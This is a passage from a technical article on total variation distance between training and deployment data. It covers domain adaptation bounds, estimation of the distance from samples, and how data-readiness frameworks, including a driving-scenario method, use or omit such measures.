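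A method without deployment labels must treat the two distributions alike, so if it is reliable for both, its sets are needlessly large for one of them. Unlimited unlabelled data would show exactly which inputs occur, but not which of them belong to the class. Han and colleagues stress that the result holds only when nothing is known about how the answers may have changed. If engineers can justify assuming pure covariate shift or pure label shift, they can again obtain guarantees without deployment labels. Otherwise they need labels, and halving the permitted error in the thresholds takes about four times as many.

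With answers from both datasets, one can measure the two parts separately. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains two classifiers to predict which dataset an example came from. One uses only the input, and the other also uses the answer. If the answer improves the predictions, the relation between inputs and answers has changed. Oda measures the improvement using Jensen–Shannon divergence, because the two parts then add up exactly to the total. In the puddle example, the inputs contribute 0.021 and the answers 0.014, for a total of 0.035.

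In tests on 202 pairs of datasets, Oda's method separated concept shift from covariate shift perfectly, as did one other method that uses the answers. Two measures of input distance wrongly ranked every covariate shift above every concept shift. But when the two sets of inputs hardly overlap, the input alone identifies the dataset, so the answer can add little to the guess even if the labelling rule has changed completely. Oda therefore treats a small answer part as inconclusive in such cases.

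### The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues

Research on domain adaptation studies models that learn from one distribution and work on another. Its best-known bounds combine the model's training error with the two kinds of change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, begin with a bound for classifiers that answer yes or no. Written with total variation distance, it is

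R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + TV(P_X, Q_X) + D

The first two terms are the error under the training distribution and the distance between the inputs. D is the difference between the probabilities that the right answer is "yes" in training and in deployment, averaged over whichever set of inputs gives the smaller result. The original formula contains twice the total variation distance, but the bounded-loss inequality shows that the factor of 2 is unnecessary. Tian (2024) leaves it out in lecture slides from Columbia University. In the puddle example, the bound is 2.6% + 15% + 1.5% = 19.1%, and the true error is 7.7%.

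Ben-David and colleagues expect D to be small in practice. They see the total variation distance as the problem, and they give two reasons for replacing it. First, nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples if the distributions may have any form. Second, it is stricter than necessary, because it covers every possible event, while a model of limited complexity can make mistakes only on certain sets of inputs.

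Their replacement depends on the class of models, H, from which the training program chooses. Two models in H disagree on some set of inputs, and the restricted divergence, d_H, is the largest gap in probability over all such sets. (Ben-David and colleagues write H∆H for these sets and double the gap, so their bound contains half of their divergence.) To see why disagreements are the right events, let f* be the model in H with the lowest sum of errors on the two distributions, and call this sum λ:

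- In deployment, f errs at most as often as f* errs plus as often as f and f* disagree.
- The frequency of disagreement in deployment exceeds the frequency in training by at most d_H.
- In training, f and f* disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most as often as f errs plus as often as f* errs.

Adding these up gives

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d_H(P_X, Q_X) + λ

The restricted divergence can be far smaller than total variation distance. In the earlier one-degree shift, the training images came from even temperatures and the deployment images from odd ones, so total variation distance was 1. Suppose each model in H outputs "yes" above some temperature and "no" below it. Two such models disagree only in the interval between their thresholds, and the shift changes the probability of any interval by at most 0.10, so the restricted divergence is 0.10. The gap between the two measures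 shrinks as H grows. If the models in H can pick out any event, the restricted divergence equals total variation distance.

Engineers can estimate the restricted divergence from unlabelled data, but when the models are complex, the guarantee is useful only with a great deal of data. For finite samples, the bound includes a term for sampling error, which grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different ways its models can classify a set of inputs. For linear classifiers with 1,600 features, this dimension is 1,601. With 100,000 unlabelled examples from each distribution, the sampling term alone is about 2.5, which makes the bound uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Ten million examples from each would lower the term to about 0.3.

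Estimating the term λ requires labelled deployment data. In the puddle example, every model gets each relabelled image wrong under either the old rule or the new one, so λ is at least 1.5 points. If λ is large, no model in the class works well on both distributions, and a small divergence does not guarantee low error on the deployment data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough deployment labels to estimate λ would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. Anyone without those labels has to argue from knowledge of the task that λ is small. In product reviews, for example, a classifier that gives positive weight to words of praise and negative weight to words of complaint should work for any product.

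An earlier version of the theory included an experiment in which a small distance did not help. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained programs to label words by part of speech, using 100 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, and tested them on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of turning words into numerical features. The distance in the table, which has a maximum of 2, comes from a linear classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of text.

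| Features | Training loss | Distance between the texts | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations of the original features | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Features based on links to words common in both texts | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random combinations made the two kinds of text look almost alike, but they also removed much of the information the task requires, and the error more than doubled. Processing two datasets in the same way can therefore bring them closer without making the data better. Only the third set of features kept both the training loss and the distance low, and it gave the lowest error.

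In the 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues used Amazon reviews from several product categories to classify clothing reviews as positive or negative. The estimated distances for books and DVDs were well above one half, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than random guessing. The bound still ranked the categories usefully, since training on more distant ones led to higher errors on clothing.

The same paper extends the bound to training on a mixture of old data and a few labelled examples from deployment. With figures close to those for the reviews, the bound is lowest when training ignores the old data once there are more than 3,130 labelled deployment examples. Even an infinite amount of old data would then do more harm than good, because collecting more of it does not bring it any closer to the deployment data.

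### When the deployment distribution lies in the future

All these bounds compare the training data with a deployment distribution from which someone can collect at least some inputs. Engineers who choose a model today for use next year have no such data. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, November 2026) applies the bounded-loss inequality to this case. The paper concerns cross-validation, a common way to choose between types of model. Engineers train each type on one part of their records, test it on another, repeat this for several splits, called folds, and pick the type with the lowest average loss. When the records extend over time, engineers usually train on a few consecutive periods and test on the next in each fold.

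To say anything about a future distribution, Baranovski has to assume a limit on how fast the distributions change:

TV(P_t, P_t′) ≤ L · |t − t′|^α

Here P_t is the distribution at time t, L is a positive constant, and α is between 0 and 1. For example, if L is 0.02 per year and α is 1, distributions five years apart differ by at most 0.10, but after 50 years the limit is uninformative because it reaches 1, the largest possible distance. The theorems also assume that the loss is bounded, all observations are independent, there are finitely many types of model to choose from, and each type approaches its best possible fit as its training data grow.

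The resulting bound limits how much worse the chosen type is in future use than the best available type. It does not limit the future error itself, which may be high for every type. The bound has three parts. The drift part is M times the sum of the distances between the periods in each fold, the most recent training data and the future. The estimation part reflects the limited training data in each fold, and the noise part reflects the limited test data.

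If all folds count equally, as they usually do, the drift part of the bound grows with the length of the records. Most folds then come from so long ago that the assumed limit on the distance is 1, so the bound approaches M and guarantees nothing. Giving recent folds more weight reduces the drift part but increases the noise, because the choice then depends on fewer test results. Putting all the weight on the latest of K folds multiplies the noise part by √K.

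Baranovski tested equal weights, the latest fold alone, and a "half-life rule" that halves a fold's weight for every five periods of age on two sets of real records. In US earnings data from 1975 to 2025, the task was to predict hourly pay from a single characteristic. Sex was the best predictor until 1982, and education was the best from 1983. With 2,000 workers per year, the latest fold alone followed this change first and did best overall, while equal weights did not follow it until 1990. With 100 or fewer, the latest fold was too noisy and did three to four times worse than the half-life rule.

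The second set of records covered US flight delays from 2010 to 2025. The departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months, and other predictors were usually best for only a month or two at a time. With at least 250 flights per month, equal weights did best, and the latest fold did worst because it followed changes that soon reversed. The half-life rule was never the worst of the three on either set.

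The flight data do not fit the idea that distributions drift further apart with time, since an old month can resemble the coming month more than last month does. L and α are unknown for real records, so Baranovski could not calculate the bound for either application. The bound's noise terms alone were about 200 times the losses he observed from choosing the wrong type of model. He therefore uses the bound only to see which way the weights should shift with more data or faster drift.

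## Estimating the distance from samples

The road example gave exact probabilities, but engineers with real data have only two collections of examples, from which they must estimate the distance between the underlying distributions. They can count how often each kind of example occurs in each collection, or train a classifier to tell the collections apart. Both estimates can be far from the true distance, usually with one too high and the other too low.

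### Comparing observed frequencies

The plug-in estimate puts observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. Engineers sort both collections into the same K categories, subtract the frequencies, add up the differences without their signs and halve the sum:

estimate = ½ Σ |X_i/n − Y_i/n|

Here X_i and Y_i are the numbers of training and deployment examples in category i, and each collection has n examples.

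If both collections come from the same distribution, the true distance is 0, but the counts still differ by chance. A category might contain 31 examples in one collection and 35 in the other. The formula adds absolute differences, which cannot cancel, so the estimate is almost always above 0. When the distributions differ, the expected estimate is still at least the true distance, because the average of an absolute difference is never smaller than the absolute value of the average difference.

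For identical sources with K equally likely categories, each difference in frequency roughly follows a bell curve with a variance of 2/(Kn). Its average size is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding up K such differences and halving the sum gives

expected estimate ≈ √(K/(πn))

Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss*, give the matching result for one sample. In the worst case, the absolute differences between observed and true frequencies sum to about √(2(K−1)/(πn)) on average when n is large. Comparing two samples with each other multiplies this by √2, and halving the result gives the formula above, with K − 1 in place of K.

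The table shows the average estimated distance between two identical sources. Each yes-or-no feature of an image, such as rain or darkness, doubles the number of categories, so the rows correspond to two, five, ten and fifteen features.

| Categories | 1,000 examples from each source | 10,000 from each | 100,000 from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
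| 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 32,768 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The formula gives a value that is slightly too high when there are about as many categories as examples. For 1,024 categories and 1,000 examples, it gives 0.57 instead of 0.53. It fails when categories far outnumber examples. For 32,768 categories and 1,000 examples, it gives 3.2, although total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the bias, because the estimate varies little between samples. Replacing one example in a sample of n changes the estimate by at most 1/n, so estimates from fresh samples of 1,000 have a standard deviation of at most 0.022. If two teams each compared samples of this size from identical sources with 1,024 categories, both would report a distance of about 0.5 and seem to confirm each other's result, even though the true distance is 0.

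Engineers can measure the noise by pooling the two collections, splitting the pool at random and computing the estimate again. An alarm on live data also needs this kind of baseline. But subtracting the baseline from the original estimate overcorrects when the sources differ. In the road example, the true distance is 0.15. Samples of 1,000 give an average estimate of 0.158 and a random split gives about 0.028, so subtracting leaves 0.130. Noise raises the estimate only in categories where the two probabilities are equal or nearly equal, which here means only clear nights. In the other three conditions, the sampled difference almost always has the correct sign, so the errors average out.

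The upward bias errs on the safe side for an upper limit. If the examples are independent, the distance between the category frequencies is, with 95% confidence, at most the plug-in estimate plus √(3/n). This limit is about 0.21 for the four road conditions with 1,000 examples from each source, which may be good enough. With 1,024 categories, it would be about 0.58 even for identical sources. Bayesian intervals for the operating conditions can also express the uncertainty.

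Continuous measurements have no natural categories. If each exact value is treated as its own category, no value occurs in both collections, so the estimated distance is always 1. The same happens with photographs, since no two are identical in every pixel. Grouping avoids this but can hide part of the difference. In the earlier example, a bell curve of brightness shifts by one standard deviation, which gives a distance of 0.38. Splitting the values into two groups halfway between the old and new averages preserves the full distance. Splitting them at the old average reduces it to 0.34, and splitting them two standard deviations above the old average reduces it to 0.14.

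Merging categories reduces noise in the estimate, but it can also reduce the true distance, so a lower estimate could result from either effect. Engineers also cannot safely choose the category boundaries that give the largest estimated distance in the same data, because they would be selecting for chance differences.

### How many examples the task requires

Researchers have worked out how the necessary number of examples grows with the number of categories. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, note that learning a whole distribution with error ε takes a number of examples proportional to K/ε². The plug-in estimate needs about as many. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*, show that its worst-case error is of the order √(K/n), so n has to be much larger than K. (Both papers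 leave out the factor of ½ in the distance, which changes the constants but not the growth rates.)

Better estimators than the plug-in estimate exist, but they reduce the number of examples needed only by a logarithmic factor. In *The Power of Linear Estimators*, Valiant and Valiant (2011) built one that needs about K/(ε² log K) examples from each source. Their later paper, *Estimating the Unseen* (2015), describes K/log K as optimal up to a constant factor. Jiao and colleagues extended the result to larger samples, where the lowest possible worst-case error is on the order of √(K/(n ln n)). Ignoring constant factors, the best method is therefore about as accurate with 1,000 examples as the plug-in estimate is with 6,900.

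The method of Jiao and colleagues removes the source of the bias. It first uses half of the data to decide whether the two frequencies clearly differ in each category. If they do, the sign of the difference is known, and the difference measured on the other half is accurate on average. If they don't, the method replaces the absolute value, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth polynomial that closely approximates it. Polynomials have unbiased estimates. For example, if X of n examples fall in a category with probability p, then X(X − 1)/(n(n − 1)) equals p² on average.

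Testing whether two distributions are equal takes fewer examples than estimating their distance. Chan and colleagues do it by adding up, over all categories that occur,

((X_i − Y_i)² − X_i − Y_i) / (X_i + Y_i)

If the sources are identical, each example in a category is equally likely to come from either. The average of (X_i − Y_i)² is then X_i + Y_i, so subtracting this sum leaves an average of 0. After division by X_i + Y_i, counts of 12 and 8 contribute −0.2, for example, while counts of 15 and 5 contribute +4. The number of examples required grows with K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or with K^(1/2)/ε², whichever is larger. According to *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), lowering the failure rate from 1% to one in a million raises the first of these terms by only 44%.

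To judge a dataset, though, engineers need to know whether the distance is below some limit, not whether it is exactly zero. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, repeat an old warning from statistics that two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution. With enough data, a good test of equality will therefore reject any dataset, however small the difference. Testing whether the distance is below a limit is much harder. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, study how to tell distributions at most ε₁ apart from distributions at least ε₂ apart. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, the number of samples needed rises to K/log K, the same as for estimating the distance.

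Canonne and colleagues found that the number of extra examples needed for tolerance depends on ε₁/ε₂² rather than on ε₁/ε₂. When there are many categories, telling a distance of 0.01 from one of 0.1 therefore takes roughly five times as many examples as telling 0.05 from 0.5, although both pairs differ by a factor of ten.

The next table compares the tasks at a fixed accuracy. Its first row, also from Canonne and colleagues, applies when one of the distributions is fully known.

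| Task | Growth with K | Increase in examples from 1,000 to 1,000,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Test equality with a known distribution | √K | 32 times |
| Test equality of two unknown distributions | K^(2/3) | 100 times |
| Estimate the distance by the best method | K/log K | 500 times |
| Estimate the distance by the plug-in method | K | 1,000 times |

These rates show what becomes infeasible as the number of categories grows, but they omit constants, so they don't give exact sample sizes. They also assume that every example is drawn from the whole distribution, whereas car makers may buy recordings from several suppliers that each cover only some conditions. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* that learning the overall distribution to a guaranteed accuracy is then possible only if every two categories occur together in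 some supplier's data. Even when they do, the number of examples needed can rise from K/ε² to about K²/ε², for instance when one common category, such as clear motorways, dominates every supplier's recordings and each supplier adds only a few others.

### Why continuous data require assumptions

With a fixed number of categories, enough data will give an accurate estimate, but this is not guaranteed for continuous data. To see why, suppose we divide the range of a measurement into a billion tiny cells. If training and deployment values both spread evenly over the whole range, the distance is 0. If a random half of the cells contains all the training values and the other half contains all the deployment values, the distance is 1.

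Suppose the engineers have 1,000 values from each source. The chance that at least two of the 2,000 values share a cell is about 0.2%. If none do, the engineers see 2,000 scattered values in either case and cannot tell which case it is, so any estimate they give will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two. A larger sample would not help in general, because the cells could be smaller still.

Jiao and colleagues cite the general theorem that, for every sample size and every method, some pair of distributions makes the expected error in estimating the best classifier's error rate almost ¼ or more. This corresponds to an error of almost ½ or more in total variation distance. In the worst case, no method beats ignoring the data and always estimating the distance as 0.5.

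Real temperatures do not jump between a billion cells, so we can reasonably assume that their distribution is smooth. Such assumptions are harder to justify for images. When a strong assumption holds, it can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In *Learning transformed product distributions*, Daskalakis, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2011) show how to learn the distribution of a sum of many independent yes-or-no quantities, such as the number of parts in a machine that fail in a year. The number of examples they need does not depend on how many quantities there are. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) also uses known structure to estimate distances between distributions with many variables.

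The problem also becomes easier if both distributions come from computer models that can report the probability of any example. *Linear time approximation of the TV distance between product distributions* (2026) starts from an exact formula. Mix the two sources in equal shares, draw an example x, and compute

|P(x) − Q(x)| / (P(x) + Q(x))

The average of this quantity is the distance. In the road example, the quantity is 0.143 for clear days, 0 for clear nights, 0.2 for wet days and 0.5 for wet nights, and its average over the mixture is 0.15. The estimate has no upward bias because the probabilities are exact, so the number of categories no longer matters.

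Small distances are still hard to estimate. If the only difference is snow in one deployment image in a thousand, the distance is 0.001, and half of it comes from the snowy images, which make up one in 2,000 of an equal mix of training and deployment images. A sample of 1,000 from that mix has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The paper therefore averages a different quantity, which it updates as the features of an example appear one by one. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) covers models that generate a sequence element by element and report their probabilities with random noise. Applying the formula directly would take a number of queries that grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the error would take 16 times as many. The paper uses a more careful estimator that needs fewer queries. Such methods suit comparisons between two generators of synthetic data,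 but no program reports the probability of a scene in real traffic.

### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

A classifier can play the guessing game from the definition of total variation distance, in which the best possible player is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. Engineers label every training example 0 and every deployment example 1, train a classifier on part of the data, and test it on the rest. No classifier can beat the best player, so its accuracy gives a lower bound:

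TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

A classifier accuracy of 57.5% implies a distance of at least 0.15, and 80% implies at least 0.6. An accuracy of 50% is inconclusive, because the distributions may be identical or the classifier may be too weak to tell them apart.

The test examples must be new to the classifier. A flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and identify all of them, so testing on those examples would give a distance of 1 for any two collections of photographs, just like the raw plug-in estimate. Neighbouring frames from one drive must also stay together in either the training set or the test set, or the accuracy no longer gives a valid lower bound.

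The formula assumes equal numbers of examples from both sources. If 95% of the images come from training, a classifier that labels every image "training" is 95% accurate without learning anything. Michel and Näf instead add the accuracies on the two sources and subtract 1, which gives 0 for such a classifier, and then subtract an allowance for chance. With 1,000 test images from each source and 60% accuracy on both, the raw result is 0.20, and the lower bound with 95% confidence is about 0.16.

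Michel and Näf also show that the usual rule for turning a classifier's score into an answer can hide a rare difference. In their simulation, the first source is a bell curve in 12 dimensions, and the second is the same except that 1% of its examples come from a cluster some distance away. The true distance between the sources is about 0.0097. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability that an example came from the second source, and tested it on 10,000 examples from each source.

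| Cutoff for answering "second source" | Flagged from the first source | Flagged from the second source | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,879 | 4,850 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 75 | 0.0009 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the sources were identical. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, random guesses about the 99% of examples that are ordinary hide the cluster, and the lower bound is 0. A method that tries all cutoffs, and corrects for doing so, gives a lower bound of 0.0022. This bound is high enough to detect the difference but is less than a quarter of the difference's true size. Rare conditions such as snow can appear in deployment in much the same way, so a cutoff of 0.5 is a poor choice for safety work.

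Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, turn the lower bound into an estimate by adding assumptions. They wanted to measure how closely synthetic data resemble real data. If both distributions are multivariate bell curves, the boundary of the best classifier is a quadratic surface, so they train a logistic regression on all the features, their squares and their products. With p features, this model has d = (p + 1)(p + 2)/2 adjustable numbers, or 66 for ten features. They also assume that few examples are almost equally likely under both distributions, and a parameter γ expresses how few. The expected shortfall of the estimate is then at most of the order

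(d log n / n)^((γ + 1)/(γ + 2))

The guarantee gets stronger as the distance between the distributions grows. It applies to the classifier's true accuracy, so estimating that accuracy from a finite test set adds further error.

In simulations with bell curves of 2 to 12 dimensions, this method had an average error of 0.002 to 0.003. A rival method that first estimates the two densities had an error of 0.008 in two dimensions and 0.115 in eight. But these simulations satisfy the method's assumptions, and when Tao and colleagues added noise, its error rose to 0.159 with moderate noise and 0.494 with the most noise. The noise probably removed part of the original difference between the distributions, which the method then could not detect. The assumption of bell curves is also a problem for safety, since a small separate cluster of snow images would violate it. The classifier's test accuracy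 would still give a valid lower bound on the distance, but the bound would no longer be guaranteed to be close to the true value.

A classifier that gives only a loose bound can still be useful for comparing distances with each other. Zsolnai, Lörch and Arnold (2025), in *Neural Total Variation Distance Estimators for Changepoint Detection in News Data*, used 197,170 articles from the *Guardian* to look for abrupt changes in the news. They trained one classifier with a separate output for each candidate date in a year. Each output distinguishes articles published in the 180 days before its date from those published in the 180 days after. The date with the largest estimated distance was, on average, 39 days from the nearest entry on a list of major historical events, compared with 111 days for a random date.

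They also tried a plug-in comparison of the frequencies of a few automatically extracted topics, which gave dates that were off by 59 days on average. Zsolnai and colleagues point out that the distance between topic frequencies equals the distance between the articles only if an article's topic contains all the information that helps to date it. On artificial tests in which the subject of the news changed abruptly, the topic comparison did slightly better than the classifier because the topics captured nearly all of the change.

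### How the choice of features changes the answer

Images have too many pixels for most methods, so engineers usually compare embeddings, which are shorter lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. Applying the same network to both distributions can reduce the distance between them but never increase it. How much it reduces the distance depends on the network.

Tao and colleagues compared real handwritten digits with digits from an image generator at three stages of its training. They used embeddings of three lengths from ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise objects, and also a random projection, which mixes the pixels without any learning. The table gives the estimated distances.

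| Representation | 100 rounds of training | 300 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 20 numbers | 0.342 | 0.153 | 0.148 |
| ResNet-18, 35 numbers | 0.412 | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| ResNet-18, 50 numbers | 0.436 | 0.193 | 0.186 |
| Random projection, 35 numbers | 0.881 | 0.569 | 0.539 |

The three stages are in the expected order in every row, although the last two columns differ by less than the variation between repeated runs. Values within each column differ much more. After 500 rounds of training, the estimated distance between the same synthetic images and the real ones is 0.15 or 0.54, depending on the representation. Because embeddings can only understate the distance, the larger value is closer to the actual distance, sampling error aside. The object-recognition network probably discards small irregularities that the random projection keeps. A project that accepted synthetic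 data at distances up to 0.2 would accept or reject these images depending entirely on the representation, so a limit means little without a specified representation.

The proxy A-distance, a common measure in domain adaptation, has the same property. It is 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error of a classifier that tells the two datasets apart, so half of it can be compared with total variation distance. In the part-of-speech experiment described earlier, half the proxy A-distance fell from 0.90 to 0.11 when random combinations replaced the original features, although the texts had not changed.

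Comparing features one at a time can miss even more of the difference. Suppose the training images contain equal numbers of clear days, clear nights, wet days and wet nights, while half of the deployment images show clear days and the other half show wet nights. In both datasets, half of the images show night and half show wet roads, so the distance is 0 for each feature on its own. For the two features together, it is 0.5. Adding up the single-feature distances would still give 0, and collecting more data would not correct this.

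These limits matter because the bounded-loss inequality requires an upper bound on the distance. A classifier that separates two datasets can prove that the distance is above some value, but failing to separate them doesn't prove that the distance is below it. Engineers can establish an upper bound for a few recorded categories by counting. Applying that bound to a model's errors requires assuming, as in the road example, that the examples within each category are distributed the same way in training and in use.

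## Using the distance to judge whether data are ready

After estimating the distance between a dataset and its intended use, engineers still need a limit to compare it with. Published frameworks for data readiness do not supply one. Most grade a dataset's documentation, format and internal quality, and none of those discussed here defines readiness by total variation distance. Engineers can instead derive a limit from a project's acceptable error rate, but they must justify that rate, the categories they count and the population they compare with.

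### What readiness frameworks grade

*Data Readiness Levels* (Lawrence, 2017) proposed three bands of data readiness, inspired by NASA's scale for new technology. Band C is about access. Its lowest level, C4, is for "hearsay data", which someone believes to exist but nobody has checked. At C1, software can load the data, and the owners have dealt with privacy and legal limits. Band B is about whether the data are what people say they are, for example whether the units are right and whether the collection was biased. Band A is about fitness for a task, so a dataset can enter it only after someone has defined the task. The same customer records might be at A1 for predicting who will leave and only at B1 for predicting who will accept a special offer.

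Comparing the training distribution P with the deployment distribution Q belongs in band A, because Q is undefined until someone has decided where the model will be used. Lawrence also points out that combining two datasets requires a new assessment, even if each has already been assessed. The distance must likewise be recalculated. In the road example, images from a supplier that records only clear days are at a distance of 0.55 from deployment. Images from a second supplier that records the other three conditions in the right proportions are at 0.45. A mix of 45% from the first supplier and 55% from the second is at a distance of 0.

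Frameworks for judging whether scientific data are ready mostly concern how the data have been processed. *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale* (Brewer, Widener and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels for data at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States: raw, cleaned, labelled, feature-engineered and fully AI-ready. At the top level, automated software has normalised the data, split them into training, validation and test sets, and stored them in files that a supercomputer can read quickly. A dataset can reach this level without anyone stating where the model will be used.

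A later tool from the same laboratory automates these steps. It can calculate Kullback–Leibler divergence, but *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI* (Wilkinson, Anantharaj and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare the tool's output with a reference file that experts prepared. A low value shows that the processing did not damage the data, but it gives no information about the conditions of use.

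*A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 criteria, most of which concern documentation, such as quantifying missing values and describing sources of bias. The framework sets no universal thresholds, because a property that helps one project can hinder another. Filling gaps in the records helps a weather model that needs complete maps, but it spoils the data for a program meant to learn how to fill gaps. Weigel and colleagues therefore advise against combining the criteria into a single score, and they say that no dataset is ever completely ready for every possible use.

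*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) comes closer to a distributional test. Its framework for military systems includes data readiness as one of five criteria, and the high levels of data readiness require representative training data and realistic tests. A drone trained only on summer images would get a low level for winter operations. Browne and Bailey suggest measuring how much of the range of inputs the data cover, but they don't name a distance between distributions. A coverage measure would detect that winter images are missing, but it would not detect a mismatch in proportions, such as winter making up 2% of the images and 40% of the missions.

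Other scales are even broader. *RAIL* (2026) describes an earlier one that divides data readiness into existence, format and quality, legality, and expert knowledge. *Assessing the AI Readiness of Construction Datasets* (2026) describes a 15-dimension framework for medical data and finds that existing approaches differ in scope, detail and the types of data they support.

Automatic readiness scores can reward changes that make data less representative. *DREAMER* (Ahangaran, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) scores tables by five measures: two kinds of correlation between columns, missing values, outliers, and overlap between classes. Its program learns how to weight the measures from the accuracy of models trained on parts of the same table. It then searches for the part with the best score and may discard up to 20% of the rows and half of the columns. Discarding 20% of the rows moves the distribution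 of the table by 0.20. If such a program removed the wet nights in the road example as outliers, the distance from deployment would rise from 0.15 to about 0.195.

Amazon's machine-learning service uses total variation distance to check datasets, but it compares the outcomes of two groups within one dataset, as AWS's *Total Variation Distance (TVD)* describes. If a college accepted 40% of one group, put 20% on a waiting list and rejected 40%, and the figures for another group were 30%, 20% and 50%, the distance would be 0.10. This can reveal unequal treatment in the records, but it can't show whether next year's applicants will resemble those in the dataset.

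### The Warwick method

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the distance to compare a suite of driving scenarios, meant for training and testing a vehicle, with the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Five factors with two values each describe every scenario: clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speed up to or above 50 km/h. This gives 2⁵ = 32 joint categories. Engineers can count each category's frequency in the suite, but they can only estimate its frequency in real driving, often from few records.

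The method therefore starts with a baseline, which is a set of frequencies that the engineers expect before they look at any records. Traffic surveys, weather archives or experts can supply it. The engineers also choose a strength n₀, which says how many imaginary records the baseline is worth. In statistical terms, the baseline and its strength define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible sets of frequencies that add up to 1. Updating it with real records only requires addition. If k_i of n records fall into category i, and the baseline frequency of that category is y_i, the new estimate is

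(n₀ · y_i + k_i) / (n₀ + n)

Nobody knows the right strength, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a range from 5 to 20. They calculate the total variation distance between the suite and the estimated frequencies at each end, and report the two results as an interval.

Suppose the car maker in the road example has 200 records from cars in use: 90 of clear days, 50 of clear nights, 30 of wet days and 30 of wet nights. Its engineers had no prior expectations, so their baseline gives each condition 25%. At a strength of 20, they add five imaginary records to each condition. The estimated share of clear days is then 95/220, or 43.2%, and the distance from the training images is 0.168. At a strength of 5, the distance is 0.155, so the interval runs from 0.155 to 0.168.

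This interval shows only how much the result depends on the strength of the baseline. It leaves out sampling error, which is larger here. Another 200 records could easily change the distance by 0.06 in either direction. The Dirichlet distribution describes this uncertainty, but the method discards it by using only each category's average estimate.

The lower end of the interval can also be wrong. Suppose 40% of a suite shows night, the baseline says 50%, and 3 of 10 real records show night. The estimated share is 36.7% at a strength of 5 and 43.3% at a strength of 20, so the distance is 0.033 at both ends. But at a strength of 10, the estimate is 40% and the distance is 0. The upper end, which matters most for a safety decision, is always correct for a fixed baseline.

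Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrate the method on invented data. In their baseline, 60% of driving is on highways and 65% is by day. Weather and speed depend on the type of road, and traffic depends on the time of day. They then build a suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately over-represents difficult conditions by multiplying the weight of adverse weather by 1.4, urban roads by 1.3, night by 1.25, heavy traffic by 1.2 and low speed by 1.15. The category that combines all five rises from 1.7% of the baseline to 3.2% of the suite. They report these distances:

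| Strength of the baseline | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 |
| 10 | 0.00227 |
| 20 | 0.00452 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.00004. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that the suite is highly representative, with an overall mismatch below 0.5%.

The example does not support that conclusion. The paper gives no operational records apart from the suite's own 1,600 scenarios, and the distances double when the strength of the baseline doubles. This happens when the records have the same proportions as the suite, because only the baseline then creates a difference. The small distances would therefore mean only that 20 imaginary records have little influence beside 1,600 others. Even if real driving had the same distribution as the suite, 1,600 independent records of it would differ from the suite by about 0.05 by chance alone.

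The stated probabilities and weights put the suite at a distance of about 0.106 from the baseline. If 1,600 separate records had matched the baseline exactly, the method would have reported 0.106 at every strength. For comparison, a suite with equal numbers of scenarios in all 32 categories would be at about 0.29. (The published distances are about three times what the stated weights would give with the suite's counts as records, so the calculation probably differed from the description in some detail.)

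Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that suites and estimates of real driving often come from the same limited data, which can hide biases they share. They also list several simplifications. The method assumes that scenarios are independent, although neighbouring moments of one drive are not. It divides continuous quantities such as speed into a few classes. Real operating domains involve many more variables, so engineers would have to decide which dependencies between them to include. The researchers recommend improving a suite until the discrepancy is below "an acceptable level", but they don't specify that level.

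### Deriving a limit from an error budget

The bounded-loss inequality can supply such a level. It says that the average error can rise by at most the range of the loss times the distance, so engineers can work backwards from the highest error they can permit:

admissible distance = (permitted error − measured error) / loss range

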